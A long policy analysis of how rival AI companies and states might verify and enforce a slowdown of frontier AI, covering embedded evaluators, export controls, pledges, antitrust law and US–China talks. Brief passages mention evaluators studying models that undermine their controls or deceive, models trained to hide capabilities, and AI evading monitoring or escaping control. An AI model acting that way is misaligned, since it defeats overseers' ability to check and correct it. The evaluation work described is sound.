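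Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a team from METR had started work, and that the company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators and was in early discussions with others. Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment and a workspace, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* (2026) notes that they can publish their conclusions without a veto from Anthropic, but the company can redact confidential details.

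These terms are better than those for the earlier *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), which had to rely solely on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic also had the right to veto that review, although it made no redactions.

METR's November assessment of research speed at Anthropic shows how the new terms work in practice. Anthropic heavily redacted the assessment, but METR was free to share its main conclusions about risk, disclose the redactions, and say which findings depended on them. Competitors still had to trust METR's judgement without seeing most of its reasoning.

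OpenAI's programme began later and looks narrower. On 16 November, its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations: Apollo Research, Goodfire, METR and Transluce. According to Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026), six Apollo staff will spend four months investigating whether models try to undermine the controls on them or on their successors. They will look at training, evaluations and internal use, and ask whether anyone could detect the models' reasoning about such attempts. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of how well OpenAI's own tests capture behaviour such as deception.

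Critics say this is much less than Altman promised. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, complained that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's staff, OpenAI must be involved before any substantive conversation.

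OpenAI told NPR that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, that it expects the relationships to deepen, and that evaluators can ask to speak to other employees. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the voluntary programme but agrees that it falls short of the pledge. Apollo did secure the right to publicly explain the limits of its work, so outsiders will at least know some of what it could not examine.

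What evaluators examine matters as much to a mutual slowdown as how freely they can move around. Apollo and Transluce are studying how OpenAI's models behave, not how fast the company is improving them. METR's work at Anthropic comes closer to checking a promise about pace. METR also works at OpenAI, so it could in principle tell each company whether the other was keeping to an agreed speed, but only if both let it share its findings. This would shorten the delay that tempts firms to cheat in Fudenberg and Koh's model.

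Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that discussion of verifying such commitments is ahead of the science. Researchers have no settled way to measure whether a powerful model might try to escape human control, and companies do not make standardised safety claims that an auditor could confirm or refute. This objection applies more strongly to promises that a model is safe than to promises about resources. An evaluator with access to a company's computing records could check how many chips the company had assigned to capability research, even if nobody could say how dangerous the resulting model was.

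Evaluators also depend on the companies they assess. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in a company they assess or rely on it financially or operationally. METR is funded by donations and has a conflict-of-interest policy, but AI companies have given it access to their models and let it use them for free. An evaluator that has to ask for access each time has some reason to stay on good terms with the company.

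A law could remove part of that dependence. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) includes embedded evaluators among five principles for legislation. An American law would help American companies trust one another, but it could not put evaluators inside a Chinese lab.

### Slowing a rival that will not agree

Unlike most inspections, export controls do not need the consent of the country they target. Since October 2022 the United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China. But Chinese companies could still rent such chips from data centres in other countries, because the chips never entered China.

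The United States moved to close this route in November 2026. Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) gives the aim as preventing companies from using remote access to get around existing restrictions. The rule took effect on 19 November. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) explains its main terms:

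- A supplier needs a licence if it knows that its chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China, Macau or another country under an American arms embargo.
- Compute is significant above 12 million units of total processing performance, an official measure of chip capacity. Data centres that work together as one system count together.
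- Data centres that already provided this much compute to such companies have 90 days to get a licence, which is until 17 February 2027, or they "face future export restrictions".
- Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies.

The threshold is low compared with a frontier training run. A chip that does 10^15 operations a second on 16-bit numbers counts as about 16,000 units, so the limit corresponds to roughly 750 such chips. At 40% use, those chips would need more than ten years for a run of 10^26 operations, but they could reach the draft treaty's ceiling of 10^24 in about 39 days. The rule is strict enough to obstruct a frontier run on rented chips but too loose to enforce the treaty.

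The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) that the Chinese developer Moonshot expected the time between its major releases to double to a year or more if it lost all access to overseas chips. The report relies on unnamed sources, and Moonshot has an interest in how governments see the controls. The estimate is also for a complete loss of access, which had not happened when the rule took effect.

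By Raschka's measure, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro was 64 days behind the best closed models at release. By a rough calculation, if every major release started that far behind and the next came six months later, the lag would average about five months. With a year between releases, it would average about eight months. With fewer chips, each new model might also start further behind, which would make the average lag longer.

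Controls slow a follower's own research, so in Gan's model it takes longer to catch up with a leader that stops. If the follower's compute stopped growing on the day the leader halted, catching up would take about 15 months instead of 12. The added delay is modest because most of this follower's progress at first comes from diffusion. Research speed in the model rises only with the square root of compute, so the controls would have to remove about 44% of the follower's compute to slow its own research by a quarter.

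Export controls are more useful against a follower that could otherwise match the leader's compute. Gan calculates that deterring a follower with equal compute takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring as in the main example, so controls that preserve the leader's compute advantage can make an agreement easier to verify.

### Objections to chip controls

The chip trade is worth a great deal to the countries that export and host chips. In May 2025, amid protests from industry and allies, the American government said it would not enforce the AI Diffusion Rule, a worldwide licensing scheme. The November rule formally repeals most of that scheme, including its controls on AI model parameters. The new rule also contains claims about the legality of past remote access that Morrison Foerster considers contestable, and the government is accepting comments until 19 January 2027. Companies and foreign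 governments may therefore still weaken the rule.

Controls on new chips also do little about the chips a rival already has, and the rival may learn to make its own. Goldstein describes China as determined to erase the American advantage in compute. If Chinese factories eventually supplied Chinese developers, American export rules would have less effect on them, and a registry that depended on the records of Nvidia and TSMC would miss a growing share of the world's chips.

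This creates a conflict between export controls and verification. A country that can buy foreign chips on condition that it registers them has a reason to accept inspections, while a country that cannot buy them at all has less to lose by refusing. But selling the chips would also strengthen the follower's research and leave less time to respond. Amodei wants the United States to seek cooperation with China on AI safety while keeping its export controls. The controls would protect the American lead during negotiations, but China might refuse to admit inspectors unless the United States relaxed the controls.

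## What AI companies have promised each other, and what competition law allows

Inspections and export controls depend on governments. American AI companies could also slow down by making promises, and since 2018 several have said publicly when they would stop. The promises treat a rival that keeps going in very different ways:

- A company that makes a unilateral commitment accepts that it may fall behind if rivals continue.
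- A conditional commitment applies only if rivals act too, for example by stopping in a way that others can verify. The company risks less, but if every company waits for the others, none of them stops.
- In a joint commitment, companies promise each other the same thing at the same time. Nobody has to go first, but this is the arrangement most likely to break competition law.

### OpenAI's charter and Anthropic's abandoned pledge

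In its charter of April 2018, OpenAI promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building artificial general intelligence first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years". The follower would stop racing and give the leader time to be careful, much as in the argument for pausing from behind.

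But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it made no promise about careless rivals. *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (Felstead, 2026) also points out that each lab might believe it is more careful than its competitors and conclude that it should keep going. In December 2026, OpenAI was still competing with every other frontier developer.

Anthropic made a stronger promise in 2023. Its Responsible Scaling Policy committed it to pausing training or delaying a release whenever its safety measures fell behind its models' capabilities, even if no other developer paused. The policy allowed some exceptions, such as an emergency caused by a reckless rival.

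Anthropic removed that commitment in February 2026. Its main reason was the first-mover problem: if careful developers paused and others did not, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told Time magazine that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead. The company also argued that tests could not show clearly when a model had become dangerous, and that no company could meet the strictest security requirements without government help.

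Anthropic still made a narrower promise, to delay development if its leaders believed both that it was ahead of its rivals and that the risk of catastrophe was significant. By September, the political scientist Dave Karpf thought Anthropic was winning the race (*Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf, 2026). If he was right, whether the promise applied depended on how dangerous Anthropic judged its own models to be.

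This reversal is the clearest case of a company citing its rivals as a reason to drop a promise to stop, but rivals may not have been the whole reason. Keeping the promise had also become very expensive, because Anthropic was growing quickly and, according to Scientific American, a funding round had valued it at close to $1 trillion by June.

OpenAI has similarly pledged to pause development if a model reaches the "critical" tier of the company's risk scale. In 2025 it added that it might adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Nolan reported that several outside experts thought the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face might have crossed the critical threshold, though OpenAI had not confirmed this. According to The Rupture Brief's *OpenAI's Chief Scientist Wants Rival Labs to Agree on a Stopping Point* (2026), Altman and Greg Brockman, OpenAI's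 president, later wrote that the company had paused training and evaluation of its top models in September "at a real competitive cost", but they named no outsider who had verified this.

### Promises that wait for rivals

In June 2026, Anthropic replaced its old unconditional promise with a conditional one. It said it expected to slow down or temporarily pause if other developers at or near the frontier verifiably did the same. But the systems needed to verify this did not exist, so the statement required nothing of Anthropic at the time.

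Such a statement could still help build trust if the companies are in an assurance game. But a company that planned to cheat would have just as much reason to make it, because every developer gains when its rivals stop. Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence of a company's intentions. If OpenAI's account of its September pause is accurate, that pause is more informative than Anthropic's statement about what it would do.

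The July staff letter contained no promises. Its signatories, who included Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki and Meta's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao, asked the American government for tools without committing their employers to use them. Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of the signatories, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

Amodei went further on 12 September with a plan in three steps. Anthropic committed to the first, admitting embedded evaluators. The second was for companies in democracies to agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, and the third was to seek coordination with authoritarian governments. Amodei thought that an extra year or two before models reached critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk. He argued that a slowdown in 2023 would have made little sense because models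 were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers.

The other companies responded within hours. Berkowitz (2026), in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*, reports that Musk surprised many observers by writing "Dario is right". Altman agreed that "we need to pace the frontier", and said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public that year because it had too much safety work to do. Hassabis said the direction was correct but the details needed working through. None of these replies included a target speed, a date or a way to check compliance. They were useful mainly because they showed each company that the others were willing to discuss a slowdown.

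Amodei also wrote that if democracies slowed down by themselves and gave up more time than their lead over China, Chinese projects would pull ahead. A year's delay is longer than a lead of three to nine months, but a company that slows down without stopping may still stay ahead. In the example of developers A and B, A starts 6 points ahead and normally gains one point a month. Two years at half speed would put A one year behind its original schedule, but still ahead of B. The gap would shrink to about 2.4 points if B's own research runs at 20% of A's full speed, and to about 0.6 points if it runs at 53%, Parrack's rough figure for a Chinese lab. If A stopped completely, B would draw level after about 12 months in the first case and 8 in the second.

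### The White House accord

On 29 September, the heads of Google, Anthropic, Meta, xAI and Nvidia, along with Brockman for OpenAI, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with President Trump. Mascellino describes its four layers of control:

- Each company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and use, including whether they break into other systems.
- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that someone fixes the problems it finds.
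- An independent outside auditor or evaluator assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board oversees all of this and receives the auditors' reports.

None of the accord's four layers limits how fast a company may develop AI, so the accord does little about the first-mover problem. It could help indirectly, because auditors already working inside a company could later check a promise about pace, and the signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

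Trump called the accord "morally binding" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord mentions possible future laws, but the vice president said the administration preferred working with AI companies to regulating them (Robles, 2026, *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord*). Amodei told reporters that the accord was only "a start".

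The table compares the main commitments and proposals.

| Commitment or proposal | Kind | If a rival continues | Who checks | What a company that breaks it faces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's charter, 2018 | Conditional | OpenAI helps a careful rival that is near the goal | OpenAI | Criticism |
| Anthropic's pledge, 2023 to February 2026 | Unilateral | Anthropic pauses anyway, with exceptions | Anthropic | Criticism |
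| Anthropic's statement, June 2026 | Conditional | Anthropic may continue too | Systems that do not exist yet | Nothing specified |
| Staff letter, July 2026 | Request to government | Not addressed | Nobody | Nothing, as it contains no promise |
| Amodei's first step, September 2026 | Unilateral | Anthropic keeps its evaluators | The evaluators | A critical public report |
| White House accord, September 2026 | Joint | Not addressed | Internal team, outside auditor and board committee | No new legal penalty |
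| OpenAI's shared limits, November 2026 | Proposed joint limit | Not settled | No outside body named | Nothing specified |

None of these promises is a contract that a rival could enforce. A company that lied about keeping one might face claims of deceiving customers or investors, but such a case would probably take years, while a secret training run takes months.

*Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) raises a related objection to Amodei's comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, arguing that bank supervisors have an effect only because the government can impose serious penalties. An AI evaluator can publish its findings, and a rival might then end its own slowdown. That prospect could deter a company that fears a renewed race, but not one that expects to win.

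### What to limit

A promise to slow down also needs a measure of speed. The Information's *OpenAI's 'Pacing 2.0' Problem* reports that Altman described to OpenAI's staff three proposals that the industry had discussed. On 22 November, Pachocki publicly proposed one such measure, perplexity.

A language model first learns by predicting the next token, a word or fragment of a word, in a huge amount of text. This stage is called pretraining. As KIberblick's *OpenAI will KI-Tempo an der Perplexity messen* (2026) explains, perplexity measures how well the model predicts text it has not seen before, and a lower number is better. OpenAI usually reports its logarithm, called the loss:

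loss = average of −ln(probability the model gave to the correct next token)

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 2 means the model is as uncertain, on average, as if it were choosing between two equally likely tokens. The table converts some of OpenAI's figures, which the company measures on private code that it keeps out of training.

| Loss | Perplexity | Typical probability given to the correct token | What OpenAI or Anthropic associated with it |
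|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 2.7 | 37% | GPT-3.5, the basis of the first ChatGPT |
| 0.90 | 2.5 | 40% | GPT-4o and o1 |
| 0.76 | 2.1 | 47% | Models began to solve open mathematical problems |
| 0.68 to 0.70 | 2.0 | 50% to 51% | Pachocki expects further "transformative capabilities" |

Pachocki proposed that developers agree on a first limit, based on perplexity and other measurements, and not cross it until they had reached a specific milestone in understanding and monitoring AI behaviour. Altman and Brockman developed the idea on 30 November. Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they wanted labs to limit how far AI may surpass people and to have safeguards in place before each step up. The limits could loosen as confidence in safety techniques grew, according to Faisal (2026) in *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence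 to Keep Humans in Control*.

A limit on compute becomes looser every year as algorithms improve. A limit on perplexity avoids this problem because it applies however the developer reached that level of perplexity. For this reason, a METR researcher quoted in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (Mowshowitz, 2026) considered perplexity a much better basis for a limit than compute, though perhaps not exactly the right one.

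In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026), Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve in return and called loss an excellent research tool. But he saw three problems with using it as a limit. The Chinese news site ifeng (凤凰网) details them in *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026).

Loss doesn't measure anything a model learns after pretraining, when developers use reinforcement learning (training on scored tasks). GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but on Anthropic's internal index of general capability GPT-4o scores 127 and o1 scores 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 but scores 137, while o3 scores 149. A limit set between their losses would therefore have stopped GPT-4.5 and allowed o3, the more capable model.

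Developers could also cheat on the measure. Kaplan argues that changes to the training method could make the loss look worse without weakening the model. For example, because OpenAI measures loss on code, a developer might hold back some of its code until a later stage of training. The differences at stake are small. Lowering the loss from 0.76 to 0.70 raises the typical probability of the correct token only from 47% to 50%.

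Finally, Kaplan objects that a limit on pretraining would encourage companies to do more reinforcement learning, which he thinks could be more dangerous. Anthropic uses thousands of reinforcement learning environments, and it has evidence that flawed ones contributed to some recent incidents. He would therefore also track a finished model's overall capability, its ability to evade monitoring and how much it speeds up AI research.

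Losses are also hard to compare between companies because Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens than OpenAI's do (Davidmanheim 2026, *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*). Two models could predict a passage equally well, each with a total loss of 9. A model that divides the passage into 10 tokens would have a loss of 0.90 per token. One that divides it into 13 would have a loss of 0.69 per token and would appear to have reached Pachocki's next range. Dividing the total loss by the number of characters would fix this, but the companies would also need to use the same test text. An outside body could hold that text and keep it secret from all of them.

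The two companies disagree less than it appears, because Pachocki never proposed using perplexity alone. Kaplan's figures are convincing evidence that a limit on loss alone would fail, but they come from an index that Anthropic runs. Developers can also game capability tests, for instance by training a model to hide what it can do. Several measures taken by an outsider would be harder to manipulate than any single one.

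A ceiling would also gradually erase the leader's lead, because followers could continue until they reached it. Followers would therefore have good reason to sign, while the leader would give up a great deal. Once the developers were level, any that secretly crossed the ceiling would immediately be ahead. If all of them instead halved their speed, the leader would probably keep more of its lead, but they would have to agree on what half speed means.

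### Why a joint slowdown may be illegal

Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against collusion, forbids agreements in restraint of trade. Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the rule of reason, weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal per se, meaning that courts condemn them without considering the reasons for them. Agreements to limit output are a standard example. Felstead argues that a joint pause looks like one, because competitors would be agreeing to stop developing and releasing products.

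Good intentions might not make a slowdown agreement legal. In 1978 the US Supreme Court considered a national engineering society's ban on competitive bidding. The society argued that competing on price would lead to dangerous work, but the court rejected this as a "frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act". Under that reasoning, judges may refuse to consider the argument that competition itself is too dangerous.

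Regulators have also taken action against companies for slowing technology together. In 1969 the US Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay pollution-control equipment, and the companies settled. In 2021 the European Commission fined Volkswagen and BMW for agreeing not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required. An AI pause is meant to protect the public, whereas these delays harmed it, but the cases show why regulators distrust rivals who agree to innovate more slowly.

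The legal risk depends on how the companies design the pause. Felstead discusses several versions of a scheme by Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models.

| Design | Antitrust risk | What keeps a developer from cheating |
|---|---|---|
| Each developer decides for itself | Low, because there is no agreement | Public pressure |
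| Each signs a separate contract with the same auditor | Moderate, because one developer's failure still stops the others | The auditor's tests and the contract |
| Developers sign a pause agreement with each other | High, and possibly illegal per se | Checks and penalties that they agree on |
| A law requires the pause | Largely disappears | Penalties set by the law |

The voluntary pause designs that best deter cheating are also the most open to challenge under competition law. Notifying rivals, verifying that they have stopped and punishing defection would all make a pause more reliable, but each is also evidence of an agreement between competitors. Companies also could not count on a court to enforce an agreement it considered an illegal restraint of trade, so a company that paused might have no remedy against one that cheated.

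A sympathetic president could not remove all of the antitrust risk, because customers and competitors can sue for three times their losses, and state attorneys general can bring cases even when the federal government chooses not to. Felstead thinks the prospect of years in court could deter companies even if they would eventually win.

Felstead accepts that frontier AI may differ in kind from engineering services, because a disaster would mostly hurt people who had never bought anything from the companies. A court might be more lenient towards a temporary pause that started when a model failed an independent test and ended when the developer fixed the problem.

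Companies can also slow down without an agreement. American courts do not treat similar behaviour by competitors as illegal in itself, so two companies could in principle pace themselves as Fudenberg and Koh describe. But they would have to be careful about what they said. In 2006 the Federal Trade Commission accused Valassis, a newspaper coupon publisher, of using an investor call to invite its rival to end a price war. A public offer to slow down if rivals do the same could raise a similar question, despite its very different purpose. Asking the government for a mandatory slowdown is much safer, because American law generally protects companies that lobby together.

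### Guidance, exemptions and legislation

The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission were reviewing their guidance on cooperation between competitors in mid-2026. Felstead suggests that new guidelines explain when a court could judge a pause under the rule of reason. Issuing guidelines would be fairly quick, but they do not bind private plaintiffs or state attorneys general.

Congress could grant an antitrust exemption, as it did in the Defense Production Act, which gives companies a defence against antitrust claims when they carry out a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and supervises. Medical suppliers used such an agreement during the Covid pandemic. An exemption would let willing companies make enforceable promises, but it would not oblige unwilling ones to join.

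Critics doubt that AI companies need an antitrust exemption. *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier* (Hanley and Rao, 2026) mainly argues that the industry's request for one is "a ruse". Even Felstead, who wants more room for safety agreements, opposes a general exemption because the industry is already concentrated. A narrower exemption could require government supervision, set an end date and ban companies from discussing prices or customers.

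Felstead considers a law requiring developers to stop at specified thresholds the cleanest solution but the least likely in the near term. Companies that obey a legal requirement are not conspiring, and a law could also bind an American company that refused to sign a voluntary agreement. In November, Amodei proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent full recursive self-improvement. He wanted states to be able to set stricter rules, and he opposed letting companies use compliance as a defence when their carelessness causes harm. If Congress passed the law, a company that cheated could face lawsuits as well as penalties.

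### Protecting incumbents, or still racing

Some critics think the leading companies want a slowdown because it would protect them from competition. Trent (2026) writes in *Pace the Frontier, Own the Referee* that the word "frontier" functions "like a moat". The Washington Examiner opinion article *Anthropic Armageddon* argues that Anthropic can afford to follow complex rules while a ten-person start-up cannot, and that restrictions on open models would push customers towards companies like Anthropic.

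This criticism is stronger for some rules than for others. A ten-person start-up is unlikely to attempt a training run of 10^26 operations, which would cost about $140 million at $2 per chip per hour. A rule that applied only above that size would not restrict the start-up and might even help it. Licences for every developer or a ban on releasing model parameters would be much more likely to protect incumbents. So would a joint agreement that let the leaders cut their research spending without fear of losing customers to each other.

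Other critics believe the companies are not slowing down at all. David Sacks, who has advised Trump on AI, dared OpenAI and Anthropic to pace themselves without waiting for the government. If they didn't, he wrote, their appeals were "just another bid for regulatory capture" or an election tactic. Sacks overlooks what a company would lose by stopping alone, but his dare is a fair test of how much the companies would give up. Basu notes that on the day OpenAI's president signed the White House accord, the company announced products meant to make AI more capable and independent. Karpf observes that Amodei was worried enough to call for a slowdown but not enough to delay Anthropic's sale of shares.

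Amodei's strategy gives Anthropic a reason to stay in front. He calls it a "Race to the Top", in which a company adopts good safety practices and its rivals copy them to attract staff and customers. He concedes that this works best for the leading company, and that being ahead also speeds up the field. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz replies that Anthropic is therefore racing to superintelligence too, which encourages others to do the same. He adds that even Anthropic's safety standards are badly inadequate.

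In November, Amodei also called pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", although he said Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could build AI safely. His view of a pause is hard to reconcile with Anthropic's June statement that it expected to slow down or pause if others verifiably did. He may have meant only that a pause was impossible in the conditions of late 2026. But a rival deciding whether to trust Anthropic would want to know which statement would apply once verification became possible.

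## Agreements and threats between rival states

In November, Amodei rejected a pause, arguing in part that "we must not allow authoritarian states to build AI first". American officials and developers who say this usually mean China, and no American law or antitrust exemption can make China slow down.

### The China objection

One objection to a slowdown is that if only American companies slow down, Chinese companies will overtake them and build the same dangerous technology under a different government. President Trump made this argument more briefly on 13 September, the day after Amodei called for pacing, when he said that "whoever wins AI wins" (Superville and Tang, 2026, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*).

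Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum identify four assumptions behind the case for racing: that someone can build artificial general intelligence soon, that controlling it brings a decisive strategic advantage, that a nation's security depends on who gets that advantage, and that another country is racing or soon will be. The last assumption is partly self-fulfilling, because racing by the United States gives China a reason to race too.

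The argument also suits the companies that make it. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* recounts that Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, took out a full-page newspaper advertisement just after Trump's inauguration in January 2025 to tell him that "America Must Win the AI War". The argument could still be correct, but there are three main replies to it.

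The first reply is that the United States can slow down somewhat without losing its lead. Most estimates put that lead at three to nine months in late 2026, and a leader that slows down without stopping keeps part of it. Trump's claim to be "leading China by a lot" supports this reply more than the objection, because a country that is far ahead can slow down more safely. But a pause of several years would use up the whole lead.

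The second is that China has reasons to fear losing control of AI. A system that escaped its developers would threaten the Communist Party's hold on power as well as everyone's safety. President Xi Jinping has said AI must develop under human control, according to *China, US to open AI 'comm channel'* (2026). Like the companies' conditional promises, his statement is weak evidence of future behaviour. Admitting inspectors to Chinese data centres would be much better evidence.

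The third reply is that the United States can make its slowdown conditional. It could slow down only if China does too, which requires verification. It could also slow down alone for as long as its lead stays above some minimum. In the example of developers A and B, A starts 6 points ahead. If A drops to half speed, its lead takes about 12 months to fall to 3 points when B's own research runs at 20% of A's full speed, and about 8 months when it runs at 53%. A could then return to full speed. Slowing down alone doesn't require China's consent, but it requires a reliable measure of the lead, and China could hide its best models.

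### What the two governments have said

In late 2026 the American government was willing to talk to China about AI risks but not to limit the pace of development. The talks began with Trump's visit to Beijing in May, when the two leaders agreed that their governments would discuss AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

Xi made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September. Hürriyet Daily News' *US, China agree to open AI incident reporting channel* reports that economic officials prepared for the visit by discussing how to share information about AI risks and warn each other of threats. Afterwards, both governments announced a communication channel for AI incidents and a dialogue that would meet in November. They also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the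 US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

Some observers compared the channel to the Cold War hotline. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, points out that it was unclear which incidents would be serious enough to use it, or what each side would have to tell the other. The channel could still help prevent a false alarm, since a government that saw signs of a secret training run could ask about them before reacting. But neither country had promised to limit training, so a secret run would not have broken any agreement. The United States and the Soviet Union opened their hotline in 1963, nine years before they first agreed to limit their strategic weapons.

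On 26 September Trump said that the United States "is not going to be putting on brakes". He also ruled out combining American and Chinese AI efforts, because "when you're leading, you don't open it up to each other" (*Trump rejects combining US-China AI efforts*, 2026). This is a direct objection to inspections, which would require such openness.

The leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reports that Xi called for the two countries to address security risks together, while Trump opposed global regulation. Trump told NBC that both favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but that they "didn't get into the definition", according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

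The most specific result was an agreement between Trump and Xi that no major military operation should begin without a human involved, as Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent described it in AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). The agreement covers how armies use AI and doesn't limit how fast either country develops it. Bessent also said that American labs had to keep their lead because it was the best defence against dangerous Chinese models. The two presidents were due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami.

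The American position reflects economic concerns as well as rivalry with China. Martin, in *Why AI's Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint*, cites a projection that spending on AI infrastructure could reach 2.5% of American GDP in 2027, so a slowdown could hurt the whole economy. Garekar (2026), in *Why Trump will not yield to an AI slowdown*, considers significant legislation or global cooperation unlikely until a major incident occurs.

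### Plan A

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2040*, a detailed scenario for a slowdown that includes China. The group offers the scenario, also called Plan A, as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In it, the two governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. The table combines dates from Gan and from *Plan A by AI 2040*, a critique of the plan.

| Year | What happens in the scenario |
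|---|---|
| 2029 | The United States and China agree to avoid a race to superintelligence |
| 2033 | Companies come under pressure to train AI that seeks the truth |
| 2035 | Frontier development pauses at about the level of top human experts |
| 2037 | AI lie detectors become reliable |
| 2040 | Frontier development restarts |

Development continues slowly between 2029 and 2035. Axios' *First look* (2026) reports that the plan's authors want several companies in several countries to scale up "slowly and safely". Rodriguez and Cox note that economic growth in the scenario would still roughly double every year.

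According to Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A*, the two governments would declare their compute, open their data centres to audits, jointly control new chips and know where existing chips are. Joint control matters because Plan A's pause lasts 60 months, and in Gan's main example growing compute ends cooperation after 18.9 months.

The two countries would also open their research to each other. Planned Obsolescence's *Total research transparency would be nice* says the appeal of transparency is learning which developments are frightening and then stopping them. The United States would give up a lot by sharing its methods, since they are part of its lead.

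If one country breaks out of the agreement, the other can resume development, provided it finds out in time. *Plan A by AI 2040* argues that the resulting race would be much faster and more dangerous than the one the plan had prevented, because the ingredients for rapid progress would have piled up during the delay. If a shortage of compute would otherwise have kept progress gradual, the plan might even cause an intelligence explosion.

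Gan's equations suggest that if compute kept doubling every six months through a five-year pause, research at a given capability would be 32 times as fast at the end as at the start. A full-speed run that would have taken 18 months before the pause would take about one month after it. If the two countries stopped adding chips during the pause, the run would still take 18 months. Plan A therefore depends at least as much on controlling new chips as on inspecting existing ones.

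In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman doubts that the inspections would work. The plan seeks declarations covering about 99% of the world's AI compute, but by the project's own assessment many of the necessary systems do not exist yet. Even if the plan met that target, the undeclared 1% could supply a secret developer about as large as DeepSeek, which had barely 1% of the world's advanced compute according to an earlier estimate from the same group.

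More broadly, Friedman objects that verification cannot give either state a reason to keep accepting the deal as its leaders and relative power change. An American president who signed in 2029 would have left office before 2040. Plan A can overcome this objection only if both governments continue to prefer the pause to a race, and the temptation to leave would probably grow as the restart approached.

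*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* proposes a stricter approach that would halt dangerous advances until development could proceed safely, while letting people keep using existing applications. Stopping at a lower level of capability would leave a defector further from superintelligence, but both countries would give up more of the benefits that Plan A lets them collect before 2035.

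### Deterrence by sabotage

Inspections and a threat to restart both depend on an agreement between the countries. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a way to restrain a rival that has not signed one. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang is the executive who had urged Trump two months earlier to win the AI war.

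"Superintelligence Strategy", a 2025 paper by Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, describes a form of deterrence called Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. A state close to superintelligence endangers its rivals whether it succeeds and dominates them or fails and loses control of its AI. The rivals therefore have good reason to disrupt the project first, by means that range from covert interference to open attack. Large AI projects are easy targets because they depend on a few big, fixed sites that are hard to protect. If every major power knows that the others can and will disrupt a bid for dominance, none has much reason to attempt one.

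Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang thought the major powers were already in roughly this position. They wanted governments to make it more stable by stating what would provoke a response, separating threatening projects from ordinary uses of AI, and placing data centres away from cities.

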